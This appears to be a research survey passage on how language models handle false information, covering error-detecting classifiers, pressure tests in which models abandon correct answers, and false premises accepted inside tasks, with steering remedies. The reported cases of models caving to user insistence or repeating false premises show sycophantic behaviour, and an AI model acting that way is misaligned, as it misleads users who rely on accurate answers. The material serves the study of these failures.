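These classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Some used logit-lens features from every layer, such as how spread out the prediction was and how highly the eventual output token ranked. Others used only the hidden state at the first output token, so they could in principle flag an answer before the model wrote it. They predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy.

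The logit-lens classifier's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome varied by model. On the trivia questions, the classifier was right 77.4% of the time for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 73.5% for that guess, and 77.9% of the time for Llama-2-13B, compared with 59.1%. For Llama-3-8B, asking the model how confident it was in its own answer worked slightly better than the classifier. All of these tests were run without added text, so they measure the detection of ordinary errors. Training the classifier requires questions with known answers.

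For prompts with a document, Liu and colleagues calculated a different score:

score = use of context − λ × use of memory

The first term measures how closely the answer's final hidden state resembles the parts of the document that received the most attention. The second measures how much the MLPs change the prediction. The constant λ puts the two on the same scale. In pairs of one correct and one false document for the same question, the correct document scored higher 79.2% of the time, averaged over four models. The model's stated confidence was higher with the correct document in only about 20% of pairs. Ties count as failures in this comparison, so a model that always outputs "90" would get 0%.

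In practice, there is normally only one document and no paired document to compare it with, so the score would need a threshold that works across questions. The comparison also combines accurate documents that confirm the model's memory with accurate documents that correct it. A good signal has to distinguish documents that correct the memory from false ones, and an average over both kinds of accurate document can hide a failure to do so.

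Detecting a bad document does not stop the model from using it. Most models stated lower confidence with an irrelevant document than with a correct one, but irrelevant documents lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 70.8% to 57.9%.

Further training may also remove an internal signal. Sutradhar and Roger found that false facts produced more words such as "false" in Qwen3-8B's middle layers than true facts did. After they fine-tuned the model to accept facts placed in a labelled block of the prompt, this difference disappeared for facts in that block. Developers would therefore have to check such a signal again after each round of training.

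### Telling the model which source to use

Instructing the model to rely on either its own knowledge or the passage adds almost no computation, but the user has to know which source to trust, and the model may not fully comply. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory passages lower performance even on tasks that call only for the model's own knowledge, though less plausible passages do less damage. Models also kept drawing on their memory in tasks where they should have used only the passage.

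Such an instruction also helped some of Jeripity Venkata's models much more than others. It is worth trying first because it takes so little effort, but its effect has to be measured for each model.

### Asking again

If the misleading text appeared earlier in a conversation, the user can start a new one and repeat the question. Dutta and colleagues tested how much this helps. They started with 1,500 short factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A scripted user then contradicted the answer, asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority. At the first turn where the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several independent ways.

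In one case, Llama 3.2 3B correctly said that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, then changed its answer to "Belgrade" under pressure. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not give it as a definite answer. In a fresh conversation, it answered "Sarajevo" confidently.

The table shows how often each model gave in, and how often those that had given in then answered correctly.

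| Model | Gave in | Correct in the same conversation | Correct in a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
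| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Two models that give in equally often can therefore differ greatly in how often they return to the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so every time, while Llama 3.2 3B rarely did. The final question was worded differently in each of the two columns on the right, so they are not cleanly comparable.

A separate test of 126 cases from five models kept that wording constant and changed only the preceding conversation. The final question always told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims.

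| Conversation before the final question | Correct answers (of 126) |
|---|---|
| Everything kept | 68 (54.0%) |
| Last message of pressure replaced with neutral text | 78 (61.9%) |
| All pressure removed, original correct answer kept | 95 (75.4%) |
| Exchange in which the model gave in removed | 96 (76.2%) |
| Fresh conversation | 114 (90.5%) |

The instruction achieved little while the pressure was still in the conversation (first row). But in the other 58 answers, the model more often hedged or declined to answer (36) than endorsed the false answer (20).

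Llama 3.2 3B accounts for 35 of the 46 extra correct answers gained by starting a fresh conversation, and was the only model with a statistically clear difference. Its figures also depend on technical details. In a corrected rerun with matched random seeds, it gave 16 correct answers out of 46 with the full conversation, up from 7 in the original test, and 41 in a fresh conversation. Six larger hosted models were misled much less often, on 4% to 22% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Of their 87 false answers, they corrected 79 in the same conversation and 75 in a fresh one, so a fresh conversation gave no general benefit.

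The success rate in fresh conversations is high partly because the researchers selected questions that each model could answer without pressure. But those are the relevant questions for a user whose model has been misled, and asking again in a fresh conversation doesn't require access to hidden states. Dutta and colleagues also tried to restore the answer by changing internal activations in 13 cases. They corrected none, but with so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 23%.

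Keeping the conversation but labelling the claim as unverified can also work. Two models repeated the falsehood in 70 of 167 cases when the history asserted it, but in only 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation. Almost all of the improvement came from Llama 3.2 3B.

The researchers then automated the re-asking. Whenever a model changed its answer, the system asked the original question and a paraphrase in two fresh conversations. If the two answers agreed, it returned that answer, and otherwise it abstained. On one set of 200 cases, the rule reduced persistent false answers from two to zero. On another 200, where the user had offered a genuine correction, the number of correct answers fell from 163 to zero because the fresh conversations didn't include the correction.

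Putting evidence in the conversation did not solve the problem. After a model had adopted a falsehood, stating the truth without support produced a correct answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the user made a false claim but included a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered correctly in only 24. They seem to follow the user's assertions more than the evidence.

### False claims inside routine tasks

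A user who doesn't notice a false claim will not think to ask again. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied requests that contain a false premise. One example was a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although the car launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when given the request alone. When the same request was part of a literature review, with instructions on format and scope, the model described the 2008 launch as fact.

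The researchers tested eight models on 300 such premises. When given a premise alone, the models corrected it 80% to 99% of the time. But every model later accepted some of the premises it had corrected when they appeared within a task. The share accepted ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1, and was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates include every premise that the model accepted without reservation under at least one of up to ten task framings, so they overstate how often a single request fails. In a related test with one framing, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises. The framings included phrases such as "no disclaimers needed". Adding only a background, such as a thesis, raised acceptance by 0.4 points on average across six models, while adding only an instruction to stick to the task raised it by 10.1. Models therefore fail partly because they obey a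 user who seemed to ask for no corrections.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model still registers the error. In 134 pairs of prompts from Qwen3.5-9B, the model assigned the false words about the same probability with and without the task. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the result would probably be the same even if the model never recognised the words as false. Attention offers a more specific clue. With the task present, the false claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in the early layers as it did without the task, but more than twice as much in the late layers.

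Two proposed remedies need no retraining. *Correction Direction Steering* (CDS) uses premises that the model corrects when they appear alone but accepts within a task. It computes the average change in hidden states from accepting to correcting, then adds that direction in a middle layer at each step of generation. *Dynamic Payload Amplification* (DPA) needs no examples. It finds the span of the prompt whose share of attention rises most between the early and late layers, averages that span's hidden states, and adds the result to the current hidden state near the end of the network.

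The table shows the percentage of 134 false premises corrected within a task, and accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B: corrected | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 77.6 | 39.6 | 21.4 |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5 | 78.9 | 38.1 | 20.6 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 12.7 | 79.8 | 20.1 | 10.0 |
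| DoLa | 34.3 | 75.9 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| CDS | 58.2 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 34.0 |
| DPA | 32.8 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 28.8 |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers chose the premises it had failed to correct. Using a random direction instead of the CDS vector corrected 10%. CDS clearly corrects more than that in Qwen, but it also lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 17 points. In Llama, the differences between CDS, DPA and DoLa are too small to rank them.

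Since models correct most false premises presented alone, a system could instead extract each factual claim from a request and check it separately. This would work least well for recent facts, because a model often cannot tell an invented product version from one released after its training. Qwen3.5-9B was most likely to accept premises about nonexistent product versions. All 300 premises were false, so neither the correction rates for isolated claims nor the scores of the two remedies show how often a model would dispute a true claim.
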